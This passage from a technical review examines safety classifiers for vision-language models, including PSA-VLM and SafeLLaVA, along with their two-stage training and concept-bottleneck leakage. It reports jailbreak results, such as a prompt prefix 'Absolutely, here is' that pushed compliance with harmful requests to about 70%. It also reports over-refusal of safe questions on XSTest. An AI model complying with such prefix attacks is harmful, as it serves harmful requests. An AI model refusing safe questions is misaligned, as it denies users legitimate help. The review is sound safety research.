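The team's earlier SafeVLM paper reports a rise in refusals of safe text questions on XSTest and acknowledges that the system is overly cautious on that benchmark. The PSA-VLM paper omits those results. It describes XSTest as mainly a benchmark for language models and says that exaggerated caution with images still needs careful evaluation.

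Both papers promise to release the code after anonymous review, and the earlier one also promises the model weights. The text of Liu and colleagues' project page doesn't mention the code or the weights. The group that built the system produced the published scores, and neither paper reports an outside replication. Without the code or the weights, other researchers can't easily check which vectors enter the language model or whether the classifier uses the question.

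### A similar classifier in HoliSafe

*HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, describes the closest later design. Its first version gave a VLM a trainable "safety meta token", similar to PSA-VLM's safety tokens. A later version replaced the token with a "visual guard module", a small classifier attached to the language model. Lee and colleagues call their models the Safe-VLM series, which is unrelated to SafeVLM. The version built on LLaVA-1.5 is SafeLLaVA.

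SafeLLaVA passes the image vectors through the whole language model, averages or otherwise pools them into a single vector at the last layer, and feeds that vector to a two-layer network. The network returns a category of harm and a probability, such as "property crimes" and 91.9% for a picture of a theft.

| | PSA-VLM | SafeLLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the classifier | Text, and image features from before the language model | Image vectors from the language model's last layer |
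| Output | One of six types and one of three levels, or harmless | A category from a list of 18 kinds of harm, or "safe" |
| Effect on the answer | Selects an instruction to add to the question | None directly |
| Image encoder | Frozen | Retrained |

Some of SafeLLaVA's categories, such as weapons and obscene gestures, are closer to observable content than PSA-VLM's types are. Lee and colleagues also produced heatmaps of the regions that most influenced the classifier, which PSA-VLM has no equivalent for. In their four selected examples, these regions included pills and a stolen item, but so few examples can't show how often the heatmaps are right.

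SafeLLaVA's classifier assesses only the image. Lee and colleagues labelled images rather than combinations of image and question, and they tested the classifier with the same request for a description of every image. It classified 89.0% of the test cases correctly. Because it reads only the image positions, its output can't depend on the question when the image comes first. This is part of SafeLLaVA's design, whereas in PSA-VLM it may be an accident of implementation.

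SafeLLaVA's language model has to judge the image and question together, and it is trained to do this on the HoliSafe dataset, which has 6,689 images and 14,246 instruction-response pairs. The dataset combines safe and unsafe images with safe and unsafe questions, including harmless images and questions that become dangerous together. The team trained the classifier and the language model at the same time, on 10,215 of these pairs and about 10,000 ordinary examples.

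SafeLLaVA produces the safety category and the answer side by side, so if an operator changed "property crimes" to "safe", the model would still refuse. Lee and colleagues say that the classifier's output justifies the refusals, but they leave using the classifier to steer the answer to future work. PSA-VLM goes further, because its verdict at least selects an instruction.

In the team's own tests, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the 7B version of SafeLLaVA complied with 8.8% of unsafe inputs on average, compared with 79.1% for the original LLaVA-1.5 and about 40% for two other safety-tuned versions, VLGuard and SPA-VL. It refused 1.3% of harmless inputs, slightly fewer than the original. This comparison favours SafeLLaVA because its training and test examples came from the same collection, but it also led on benchmarks from other groups. On VLSBench, which pairs unsafe images with harmless-looking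 text, 69.8% of its answers were safe, compared with 27.0% for SPA-VL and 21.3% for VLGuard. The team didn't test PSA-VLM.

The benchmark results only partly support PSA-VLM's premise that images are the weak point of VLMs. Lee and colleagues conclude that unsafe images are more dangerous than unsafe text, and GPT-4o fits this pattern. It complied with 44.0% of harmless-looking questions about unsafe images but only 15.0% of unsafe questions about safe images. However, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model on which PSA-VLM is based, complied with 70.9% of the harmless-looking questions about unsafe images and 75.9% of the unsafe questions about safe images. A classifier that ignores the question would miss this second group.

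Newer models do better on HoliSafe but still sometimes fail. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 VLMs with a different judge. Without tools, the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse ranged from 10.2% (GPT-5.4) to 60.5% (AdaReasoner, a small open model). All 11 did worse when they could use tools, such as one for zooming in on the image.

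It is unclear how much SafeLLaVA's classifier contributes to its safety. Lee and colleagues varied the size of the module and the number of ordinary training examples, but they don't report results for a model trained on the same data without the module. The classifier can't change the answer directly, so it could only improve safety by changing the features the language model learns during training. The new training data may account for most of the improvement.

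## The two-stage training recipe

SafeLLaVA's developers trained its classifier and language model together. Liu and colleagues trained PSA-VLM's safety modules first, with the rest of the VLM frozen, and then trained the language model. The order matters because a language model trained at the same time as the safety modules can learn to answer without using the concepts.

### The images and their labels

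The team collected risky images from existing datasets and sorted them by hand into the six types and three levels. Some datasets contained only images, so the team added questions, either generated by GPT-4 or based on templates written for each kind of risk. They then sampled the data to make the types more equal in size.

| Risk type | Largest sources (items available) | Other sources (items available) | Examples used |
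|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Closed collection of harmful political images (5,000) | Risky political behaviour (166), crowd activity (93) | 2,187 |
| Illegal risk | Pornography (57,291) | CAPTCHAs (200), sexually explicit images (199), jailbreaks (22) | 3,370 |
| Insults and bullying | Cyberbullying images (5,202) | Violent behaviour (272) | 1,204 |
| Fairness | Stable Bias (2,040) | Discrimination (345) | 1,917 |
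| Privacy | Personal data (1,300), celebrities (1,000) | None | 899 |
| Misleading content | Visually misleading examples (1,600) | Professional advice (134), misleading text (100), disinformation (73) | 1,622 |

The total is 11,199 examples. Harmless examples came from LLaVA's training data and from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

Some types are narrower than their names suggest. Only 222 of the available illegal-risk items are CAPTCHAs or jailbreaks, so unless the team used some items more than once, at least 93% of the illegal-risk examples are sexual. A classifier could score well on this type by detecting nudity, without learning anything about drugs or weapons. Similarly, at least 88% of the political examples came from the closed collection, which the team says it can't publish for legal reasons, so other researchers can't rebuild the training set exactly.

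Most of the datasets also supplied only one type of risk, and the harmless images came from other datasets. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise a dataset's style instead of the risk. Accuracy on risk type averaged 94% in the team's tests, but the test images came from the same sources, so this result doesn't rule out the problem. Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in another benchmark, where colour statistics alone separated safe from unsafe cases. The question templates could cause a similar problem, since their wording may reveal the type of risk.

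Neither paper reports how many people assigned the labels or how often they agreed. UnsafeBench's annotators often disagreed about whether an image was unsafe at all, and choosing among three levels of severity is probably harder.

### Stage I: training the safety modules

In Stage I, the team froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only the safety projector, safety tokens and safety head. They used about 14,000 examples, made up of the 11,000 risky ones and about 3,000 clean samples. That number of clean samples gave the best recognition of risk.

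The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{I}} = \mathcal{L}_t + \mathcal{L}_l + \mathcal{L}_{\text{LLM}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_j = -\sum_i \log p_{j,i}, \qquad j \in \{t, l\}$$

Here p_{t,i} is the probability that the safety head gives to the correct type for example i, and p_{l,i} is the probability it gives to the correct level. If the head gives the correct type a probability of 0.55, that example adds 0.60 to the loss, while a probability of 0.11 adds 2.21. The third part, L_LLM, is the usual language-model loss, which falls as the model gives the words of the desired answer a higher probability.

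Although the language model is frozen, the safety modules can still be trained on its errors. The training algorithm traces the error in the answer back through the frozen layers to their input vectors, then adjusts the safety tokens among those vectors so that they learn to steer the model.

Stage I took about an hour. The main text and a table of settings list four A100 GPUs for this stage, but another passage in the supplement lists eight for every stage. Four is more likely because, with the other settings, it gives 128 examples per update in both stages. At that batch size, three passes through the data take about 330 updates.

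### Stage II: training the language model

In Stage II, the team trained the language model with LoRA on about 100,000 examples and kept only L_LLM as the loss. They added rank-256 LoRA matrices to every linear layer of the language model. LoRA normally multiplies its update by a constant divided by the rank. The team set that constant to 16, so each update would be scaled to one-sixteenth of its raw size.

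Most of the examples in Stage II were harmless, because this stage was partly meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. The data table lists 81,978 clean samples, which would be 88% of the total if the team also used all the risky examples. Three passes through the data took about eight hours on eight GPUs, or 64 GPU-hours, compared with four for Stage I.

The papers give conflicting accounts of whether the safety modules were also trained during this stage. The main text of the PSA-VLM paper says that the language model was trained "alongside the safety modules", but its table of settings lists only the language model as trainable. In the earlier SafeVLM paper, Liu and colleagues state twice that the safety modules were frozen.

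The modules were probably frozen, at least for the 7-billion-parameter model. The identical scores in the two papers presumably come from the same training run, which the SafeVLM paper describes more explicitly. The 13-billion-parameter results appear only in the later paper, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them.

If the safety modules did change in Stage II, they could have drifted towards whatever features improved the answers, because the loss in that stage does not penalize a wrong type or level. This would amount to joint training with λ set to zero, which turns a CBM into a black box, as *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes.

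### Why the concepts come first

If the team had trained everything at once on pornographic photographs paired with refusals, the language model could have learned to refuse from the ordinary image features, which contain plenty of information about nudity. The answer loss would then have fallen whether or not the safety modules contributed anything.

Simultaneous training would also make leakage more likely. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that jointly trained models are more prone to it than sequentially trained ones, in which the final decision does not influence the concepts.

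Even so, a concept predictor trained first can leak information. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) shows this with artificial data in which each example has exactly one of three concepts. A model given the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. Training a concept predictor and then a label predictor on its outputs raised accuracy to 95.9%. The concept predictor had never been trained on the labels, but because its scores were continuous, they contained more information about each example than the name of its concept did.

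*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to such "soft" values, as opposed to yes-or-no concepts. PSA-VLM's written instructions avoid most of this problem. It has 18 instructions, one for each combination of type and level, and a harmless input gets none, so the language model can receive only 19 different messages this way. But if the safety features also enter the language model, they can carry far more information than the type and level.

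The two-stage order does more to preserve the concepts' meaning than to ensure that the language model uses them. When the language model becomes trainable in Stage II, it can still use the ordinary image features, and no term in the loss rewards it for relying on the safety modules instead.

### Where the recipe fits among Koh's three regimes

PSA-VLM most closely matches sequential training, since it trains the concept predictor first and the part that produces the output second, but it differs in two ways.

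Stage I already includes the answer loss, and Koh and colleagues would call training on concepts and outputs at the same time joint training. How much this affects the concepts depends on whether the safety features enter the language model, which the PSA-VLM paper leaves unclear. If they do, the answer loss can reshape them. If the language model receives only the ordinary image features and the first set of safety tokens, the answer loss can't reach the safety projector or the classifiers, so only the concept loss trains them.

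The other difference is that PSA-VLM's language model apparently never trains on the predicted types and levels in Stage II, whereas the second part of a sequential CBM trains on predicted concepts. Both papers describe adding the written instructions when the system is in use, and the training formula doesn't include them. The system therefore relies on the language model's existing ability to follow instructions. For example, if the safety head often mistakes film posters for deceptive advertising, the language model doesn't learn in Stage II to discount the resulting warnings.

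In a fully sequential version, the team would train the safety head on types and levels alone, freeze it, add its instructions to the training questions, and then train the language model on suitable answers. Neither paper reports such a version, or one that trains everything at once, so the benefit of the recipe's order remains untested.

### What each stage gained

Besides RTVLM, the team used three further sets of risky images, on which a GPT-4 model also rated the answers out of 10.

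| Test | Model size | Original LLaVA-1.5 | After Stage I | After Stage II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTVLM | 7B | 6.39 | 8.18 | 8.26 |
| RTVLM | 13B | 6.55 | 8.40 | 8.46 |
| Politics | 7B | 7.00 | 9.00 | 8.91 |
| Politics | 13B | 6.67 | 9.49 | 9.13 |
| Pornography | 7B | 1.19 | 7.49 | 6.82 |
| Pornography | 13B | 1.11 | 8.37 | 8.72 |
| Cyberbullying | 7B | 5.67 | 6.43 | 7.20 |
| Cyberbullying | 13B | 6.16 | 6.87 | 7.45 |

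On RTVLM, Stage I accounts for about 96% of the total improvement in both models, with a sixteenth of the computing time. Liu and colleagues conclude that most users won't need Stage II. Their result is plausible because, at the highest level of risk, the instructions include an order to refuse, which even a frozen language model can usually follow.

The improvement over the original LLaVA may be less precise than it appears in the table. RTVLM had no official train/test split, so the team trained on a random 80% and tested on the remaining 20%. The jailbreak scores suggest that the original LLaVA was tested on more of the benchmark. Its score of 7.14 is consistent with an average over all 22 jailbreak examples, whereas PSA-VLM's scores are all multiples of 0.25, which is consistent with an average over four. If so, part of the difference between 6.39 and 8.18 could come from the choice of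 test questions, although a gap this large is unlikely to disappear.

Stage II's gain on RTVLM is much less certain. The overall score weights ten tasks equally, although the jailbreak task has only four examples. The 7B model's jailbreak score rose from 9.00 to 9.50, a total of two points across those four examples. Without the jailbreak task, the average rises by only 0.02. The team retrained and retested its best model three times and found little variation, but acknowledged that this doesn't establish statistical significance.

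On the other image tests, Stage II had mixed effects. Cyberbullying scores rose by more than half a point in both models, while political scores fell slightly. The pornography score fell from 7.49 to 6.82 in the 7B model but rose in the 13B model. On the team's scale, a score of 7 or 8 means the model correctly refused to discuss the image, and 5 or 6 means it was evasive or slightly inappropriate. Training on tens of thousands of ordinary captions may have made the 7B model more willing to describe whatever it saw, but this doesn't always happen, since the 13B model's score rose.

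Stage II also made little difference to attacks that used only text. Liu and colleagues tested SafeVLM on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. The original LLaVA complied with 6.5% of them, compared with 1.7% after Stage I and 1.9% after Stage II. When the instructions also told the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here is", the rates were 78.3%, 67.6% and 69.9%, so neither stage protected the model well against this attack. On XSTest, the share of safe questions the model answered rose by only 1.2 percentage points after Stage II, so most of the added caution from Stage I remained.

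### Two other staged recipes

Other researchers have split the training of image safety systems into steps. Bethany, Wherry and colleagues (2024), in *Image Safeguarding*, built ConditionalVLM to describe unsafe images to human moderators. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, built ProKDA to decide whether memes are hateful.

| | PSA-VLM | ConditionalVLM | ProKDA |
|---|---|---|---|
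| First step | Train safety modules on type and level | Train separate image classifiers | Train the VLM on background knowledge and labels |
| Second step | Train the language model on mostly clean examples | Use the classifiers to guide the connector between image and language model | Train the VLM to answer yes or no |
| Third step | None | None | Train again on uncertain cases |
| Readable step before the answer | Type and level | Category of unsafe image | None |

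Bethany and colleagues began with three conventional image classifiers, one each for sexually explicit images, cyberbullying and self-harm. The first two used the same sources of pornography and cyberbullying images as PSA-VLM later did. The classifiers were 98.9%, 91.9% and 97.6% accurate on held-out images.

Their outputs then served as a control code c for the Q-Former, the module that selects image information for the language model in a VLM called InstructBLIP. The Q-Former does the same general job as LLaVA's projector, but it can also take account of a text instruction. The training objective makes each part of its output L depend on the code as well as on the parts before it:

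$$p(L \mid c) = \prod_i p(L_i \mid L_{<i},\, c)$$

A language model turns the result into a description. The classifiers are separate networks trained beforehand, so errors in the descriptions don't change their categories. This is closer to sequential training than PSA-VLM is, because the second part uses the classifiers' outputs as an input during training. The image features still let information bypass the classifiers.

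The team asked ConditionalVLM general questions about 2,000 unsafe images of each kind. Three of the researchers judged whether its descriptions would let a moderator identify the kind of image. They approved 94.5% of its descriptions of sexual images, 99.5% for cyberbullying and 99.0% for self-harm, compared with 80.0%, 23.0% and 47.0% for InstructBLIP. These tests used only unsafe images, so a model that described everything as dangerous could also have scored well. The judges also worked on the project, which may have biased their ratings.

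Average accuracy on nine more specific questions rose by about 38 percentage points, but accuracy on whether an image contained weapons fell from 99.2% to 94.0%. No classifier had been trained specifically on weapons, so the general warning about cyberbullying may have led the model to give less weight to what was visible.

Bethany and colleagues also changed the classifier signal from 1 to 0 for an image of women in a bar. The model described a "potential erotic dance" with the signal on, but described the women as simply dancing with it off. This is an intervention in Koh and colleagues' sense, but the paper gives only one example, and the category was no more specific than PSA-VLM's types. A moderator could see that the classifier had flagged sexual content but not which part of the picture triggered the flag.

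ProKDA provides better evidence about the order of training. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to search Wikipedia for background on each training meme and to explain its text, image and combined meaning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM, first on these explanations and then on yes-or-no answers. Finally, they selected training memes on which the model's confidence was below a threshold (60% for the 7B version) and trained the model on them to prefer the correct answer to the opposite one.

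On the 1,000 test memes from the Hateful Memes Challenge, the stages had the following effects:

| Training | Accuracy, 3B model | Accuracy, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 63.4% |
| Explanation and verdict together | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| Verdict only | 72.2% | 75.6% |
| Background, then verdict | 76.5% | 81.9% |
| Verdict, then uncertain cases | 76.2% | 80.4% |
| All three stages | 80.2% | 83.5% |

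Training the model to write an explanation and a verdict in one response made it less accurate than training on the verdict alone, but teaching the background first made it more accurate. Xu and colleagues attribute this to interference between the two tasks. The comparison supports separate stages, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their order, because the staged models received additional rounds of training and nobody tested the verdict stage first. The background stage also included verdicts, since its target responses contained the hatefulness label.

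The finished model answers yes or no directly and gives an explanation only on request. Human raters scored its explanations 3.67 out of 5 for soundness, compared with 2.14 for the original model. However, a moderator who corrected an explanation would not change the model's answer. The background knowledge can be read in the training data, but when the model judges a new meme, that knowledge exists only in its weights.

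## Whether predictions really pass through the concepts, and what accuracy that costs

A model can list accurate concepts and give a correct answer without having used the concepts to reach it. Koh and colleagues' definition of a concept bottleneck rules this out. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, write the condition as

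$$p(y \mid c, x) = p(y \mid c)$$

The output y must depend on the input x only through the predicted concepts c. For example, if two knee x-rays receive the same ten clinical values, the model must give them the same arthritis grade, however different they look.

The condition describes the model, not the disease. A doctor may notice something in one of those x-rays that none of the ten values captures. A strict model can't use that information, so the bottleneck may reduce its accuracy.

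### The condition applied to PSA-VLM

PSA-VLM's input has two parts, an image v and a question q. No chatbot could answer a question that reached it only as a risk label, so a fair version of the condition treats the question as known and restricts only the image:

$$p(y \mid c, q, v) = p(y \mid c, q)$$

PSA-VLM meets this condition on some of its paths and breaks it on others.

| What the path carries | Can it carry more about the image than the type and level? |
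|---|---|
| Predicted type and level | No, these are the concepts |
| Warning text added to the question | No |
| Safety tokens | No, they are the same for every image |
| Original image features | Yes |
| Safety features, if they enter the language model | Yes |

The warning text illustrates a strict bottleneck, because only an image's type and level can affect the wording. According to Liu and colleagues, every image classed as illegal risk at the lowest level triggers the same sentence, which gives pornography and violence as examples of the danger. A CAPTCHA classed this way would therefore come with a warning about pornography.

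PSA-VLM's language model receives the original image features, so its answers don't depend only on the concepts and the question. For example, the classifiers should label harmless photographs of a beach and a bicycle "clean", and neither should trigger a warning. If the answer depended only on the concepts and the question, PSA-VLM would have to describe both photographs in the same way. It can tell them apart only because of the original features.

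Liu and colleagues' equations put the original image features into the combined input, which contradicts their description of the system as a strict bottleneck. Their formal definition maps the input to safety concepts and then maps the concepts to both the safety label and the written answer. They also say that the modules ensure that "only aligned, concept-driven representations" influence the model's decisions.

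### Is a side channel the price of generality?

A VLM arguably needs a side channel around the concepts to answer ordinary questions. PSA-VLM's 19 possible messages can carry at most log₂ 19, or about 4.2, bits of information about an image, far too little to describe it.

This is a good reason to use image features to describe a beach, but a weaker reason to use them to decide whether to refuse a request. A developer could separate the two tasks with a few lines of code that decline every request with a high predicted level of risk and pass the rest to the language model along with the full image. The language model could still refuse some of those remaining requests for other reasons.

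PSA-VLM has no such gate. Its warnings are instructions to a language model that also receives the image, so the model may answer a request the classifiers label dangerous or refuse one they label harmless. A refusal may result from the predicted type or directly from the image features.

A written description of an image is readable and can carry much more information than six types and three levels, so the reply is also wrong to assume that a readable bottleneck must be that narrow. Researchers have tried using such descriptions for classification, and the results give some idea of what a wider bottleneck would lose.

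### How a concept score can carry more than its name

A side channel is visible in a diagram of the model. Leakage is harder to spot because the extra information travels through the concept scores themselves. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

The true concepts are c, the predicted scores are ĉ, and the correct label is y. H measures uncertainty in bits and is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when two outcomes are equally likely. Leakage is how much the predicted scores reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the true concepts.

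Suppose a picture is unsafe if it shows a weapon or an injury, but the bottleneck has only one concept, "weapon". Four kinds of picture are equally common, and two models score them as follows:

| Picture | Correct label | Faithful "weapon" score | Leaky "weapon" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Safe | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Injury only | Unsafe | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Weapon only | Unsafe | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | Unsafe | 0.9 | 0.9 |

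With a threshold of 0.5, both models identify weapons perfectly. A test of concept accuracy would not distinguish them.

The faithful score can't distinguish an injury from a harmless scene, so the best rule based on it labels 75% of pictures correctly. A rule that calls every picture with a leaky score above 0.25 unsafe labels 100% correctly. If we know whether a picture contains a weapon, the average uncertainty about its label is 0.5 bits, because the uncertainty is zero for the half with weapons and 1 bit for the other half. The leaky score removes all of this uncertainty, so its leakage is 0.5 bits.

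In the leaky model, a weapon score of 0.4 indicates an injury, so it is a mistake to read it as "probably no weapon". If a reviewer corrected the score to 0.1 because the picture contains no weapon, the verdict would change from unsafe to safe, and the accurate correction would have caused an error.

### The early findings, and a disagreement about yes-or-no concepts

Researchers identified the problem soon after Koh and colleagues published their design. The artificial-data experiment in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, by Mahinpei and colleagues, was one early demonstration. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn*, Margeloiu and colleagues traced concept scores back to the pixels that influenced them and found that these pixels often did not match the property the concept named.

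*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) described a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to leakage. According to the summary in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), continuous concept scores raise accuracy but leave a lot of room for leakage. Training the model's two parts independently on yes-or-no concepts makes it much more resistant to leakage but considerably less accurate.

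Makonnen and colleagues report that Mahinpei and colleagues still found leakage with yes-or-no concepts, though less of it. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, say that a "hard" concept bottleneck cannot leak, but they define "hard" as having both yes-or-no concepts and independent training, so the label predictor never learns from extra information in the concept predictions.

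Errors can still carry information. Suppose the one-concept model gives only yes-or-no answers and wrongly reports a weapon in half of the injury-only pictures. By Makonnen and colleagues' formula, it leaks about 0.16 bits, because a false report of a weapon reveals that the picture is unsafe. This leak improves the label predictor's accuracy even though the predictor didn't learn to exploit it.

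PSA-VLM's warnings can carry information in the same way, through the classifiers' mistakes. If the classifiers often labelled film posters as misleading content, that warning would partly indicate that the image was a film poster.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen and colleagues estimated leakage by training two classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts plus the predicted scores, and comparing their errors. They tested the method on artificial data with 50 or 200 concepts, where they could control how much extra information entered the scores. The estimates generally rose and fell with the true amount of leakage, and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was the most reliable classifier. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for true leakage, so small estimates call for caution.

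This formula can miss leakage when the true concepts completely determine the label. If the bottleneck in the weapon example also had an accurate "injury" concept, the true concepts would leave no uncertainty about the label for the scores to remove, so the measured leakage would be zero. Yet the "weapon" score could still be 0.4 for injuries, and a label predictor could still rely on it.

Parisini and colleagues' approach covers this case because it examines each concept separately. Their concepts-task leakage score compares how much the predicted concept and the true concept each reveal about the label. In the example, knowing whether there is a weapon gives 0.31 bits about the label, while the leaky weapon score gives 0.81. Their interconcept leakage score compares how much the predicted and true values of one concept reveal about another concept. Weapons and injuries are independent in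 these pictures, so the true "weapon" value gives no information about injuries, but the leaky weapon score gives 0.5 bits.

The team demonstrated the problem on artificial data in which the label was positive if either of two concepts was present. With independent training and yes-or-no concepts, the scores for the first concept clustered near 0 and 1, as they should. With joint training and a concept weight λ of 1, the scores also reflected the other concept and the label. At λ = 0.01, the distribution of scores resembled the label more than the concept. Koh and colleagues also used λ = 0.01 for their bird classifier, although the two studies may scale their losses differently.

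Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to concept representations with too much capacity, missing concepts, an unsuitable rule for combining concepts, and too little training on the concepts. In one of their examples, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts records. A model trained for accuracy may encode that information in "tumour grade", and a doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for the wrong reason.

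### Measuring dependence on a side channel

Debot and Marra studied models that have a side channel by design. They describe all of them with one formula:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\, p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid c, z)$$

The side channel z can be anything the model computes from the input besides the concepts, such as a vector of unlabelled features. It is switched off by replacing p(z|x), which depends on the input, with a distribution p(z) that doesn't, for example the average of p(z|x) over the training examples. This is called bottleneck mode, because the input can then affect the output only through the concepts.

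Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the model makes the same prediction in both modes:

$$\text{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}[y_x = \bar{y}_x]\big]$$

The prediction is y_x with the side channel on and ȳ_x with it off. A score of 1 means switching off the side channel never changes the prediction.

The experiments tested several designs on two datasets. CelebA has about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as blond hair. The attributes used as concepts don't fully determine the attribute to be predicted. In MNIST-Addition, the model predicts the sum of two handwritten digits, so the digits are a complete set of concepts.

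On MNIST-Addition, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even when they could have computed the sum from the digits. With an added penalty for disagreement between the two modes, models with a flexible final predictor learned to avoid the side channel and stayed accurate. On CelebA, where the concepts are incomplete, relying less on the side channel reduced accuracy.

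The penalty can reduce a model's reliance on unlabelled features with little loss of accuracy. For a model that uses a linear rule to predict whether a CelebA face is young, the highest accuracy was 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Many of the largest weights belonged to unlabelled features without the penalty, but with it they belonged mostly to readable attributes such as grey hair. The penalized model still has a side channel but depends on it less.

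Even with a complete set of concepts, a model can lose accuracy if its final rule is too simple to combine them. Debot and Marra give the example of a label that is true when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two can separate those cases, so a linear model has to get the combination from its side channel. On MNIST-Addition, linear designs were accurate when they depended on the side channel and inaccurate when they didn't.

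The score would be useful for testing PSA-VLM. A researcher could keep the warning that a risky photograph triggers, replace the photograph's image features with those of randomly chosen photographs, and check whether the model still refuses. If it did, the warning would be enough to produce the refusal. The result would need careful interpretation, because the swapped features might conflict with the warning in ways that never occurred in training. Liu and colleagues report no test of this kind.

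For safety, such a test should use risky inputs. Suppose a model answers 950 harmless requests whether the side channel is on or off, but refuses 50 risky ones only when it is on. The score would be 95%, although every refusal depended on the side channel.

### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

Koh and colleagues found little or no loss of accuracy when they trained the bottleneck jointly. On the knee x-rays, its typical error in the arthritis grade was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the 200 bird species, its accuracy was about 80%, compared with 82.5% for the ordinary network. Independent training gave only 76% on the birds.

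A small loss of accuracy is plausible for the x-rays, where the concepts nearly determine the grade, but the bird results are harder to interpret. Joint training recovered about four of the 6.5 points that independent training lost, but it also gives the concept scores more opportunity to leak information beyond the attributes themselves. We can't tell from accuracy alone how much of the recovery came from better use of the attributes.

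Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a more extreme version of this problem in recent designs. Many of these use a VLM to score concepts automatically, which avoids the cost of labelling them by hand. A matrix W_c turns image features f(x) into concept scores, and another matrix W_f turns the scores into a prediction:

$$W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x)$$

The matrix W_c turns image features into concept scores, and W_f turns those scores into class predictions. Applying one after the other is equivalent to applying a single matrix W. If there are enough independent concept scores, W_f can undo whatever W_c did, and the model becomes an ordinary linear classifier with concept names attached. Models still reached more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, when their concepts were replaced with random strings of letters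 or with terms from Roman law.

These models satisfy the strict condition because their predictions depend on the image only through the scores, but the scores don't represent what their names suggest. A strict bottleneck therefore guarantees that predictions pass through the scores, but researchers have to check separately that the scores represent the concepts.

As a remedy, Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the concept predictor. The model reached about 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 with relevant concepts and roughly 25 points less with random ones, so the choice of concepts now mattered. But the roughly 60% accuracy with random concepts is far above the 1% expected from guessing, so the concept scores evidently still carried a lot of information that the concepts' names didn't describe.

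The team also trained the label predictor to imitate an ordinary linear classifier, a technique called distillation. This narrowed the accuracy gap, as did a stronger image encoder. The team acknowledges that researchers still need to check the distilled models for leakage.

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) came closer to ordinary accuracy with fewer concepts. Its method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks image features into thousands of simpler patterns. It uses an ordinary classifier as a teacher. In each round, the method finds the images on which the bottleneck disagrees most with the teacher, looks for patterns in the regions that only the teacher uses, and adds the pattern that best explains the remaining difference. On six image datasets, the final models used an average of 145 concepts and were 0.4 percentage points less accurate than their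 teachers.

The following comparisons use the same image or text features on both sides, except in Koh and colleagues' study, which trained the networks from end to end:

| Model | Task | Accuracy through concepts | Accuracy without a bottleneck | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, independent | 200 bird species | 76.0% | 82.5% | −6.5 |
| Koh and colleagues, joint | 200 bird species | 80.1% | 82.5% | −2.4 |
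| Tapli and colleagues, no distillation | ImageNet100 | 82.3% | 91.3% | −9.0 |
| Tapli and colleagues, distillation | ImageNet100 | 85.5% | 91.3% | −5.8 |
| Tapli and colleagues, stronger encoder | ImageNet100 | 96.1% | 96.6% | −0.4 |
| Tapli and colleagues, no distillation | Places365 (scenes) | 33.6% | 47.3% | −13.7 |
| Tapli and colleagues, distillation | Places365 (scenes) | 35.4% | 47.3% | −11.9 |
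| Stammer and colleagues | AG News (topics) | 90.4% | 90.5% | −0.2 |

The loss in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to nearly 14 points, depending on the task, the encoder and the concepts. Scenes are a hard case, perhaps because they depend on how objects are arranged as well as which objects are present.

AnyBottle's small accuracy gap doesn't prove that its concepts are good. When Stammer and colleagues chose patterns at random instead of by their method, the models needed 231 concepts and were still only 2.1 points less accurate than their teachers. However, the images that activated a given random pattern had less in common. The method also copies any misleading shortcut the teacher uses. The team argues that leakage is limited because each concept is a single non-negative number, but didn't measure the leakage.

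On skin lesions, the most specialised image task, AnyBottle needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own final accuracy, compared with 27 or fewer on three of the other image datasets. A few concepts may be enough to tell a golf ball from a chainsaw, but classifying medical images and policy violations can depend on much finer distinctions.

### Replacing the concept list with a description

Cagliyan and colleagues tried a bottleneck made of ordinary sentences. For most datasets, a frozen VLM (the small Qwen3-VL-2B) generated five captions for each image, and a program removed the names of the classes and of the broader groups they belong to. A separate text classifier then predicted the label from the captions alone, and its training couldn't change how the VLM generated them.

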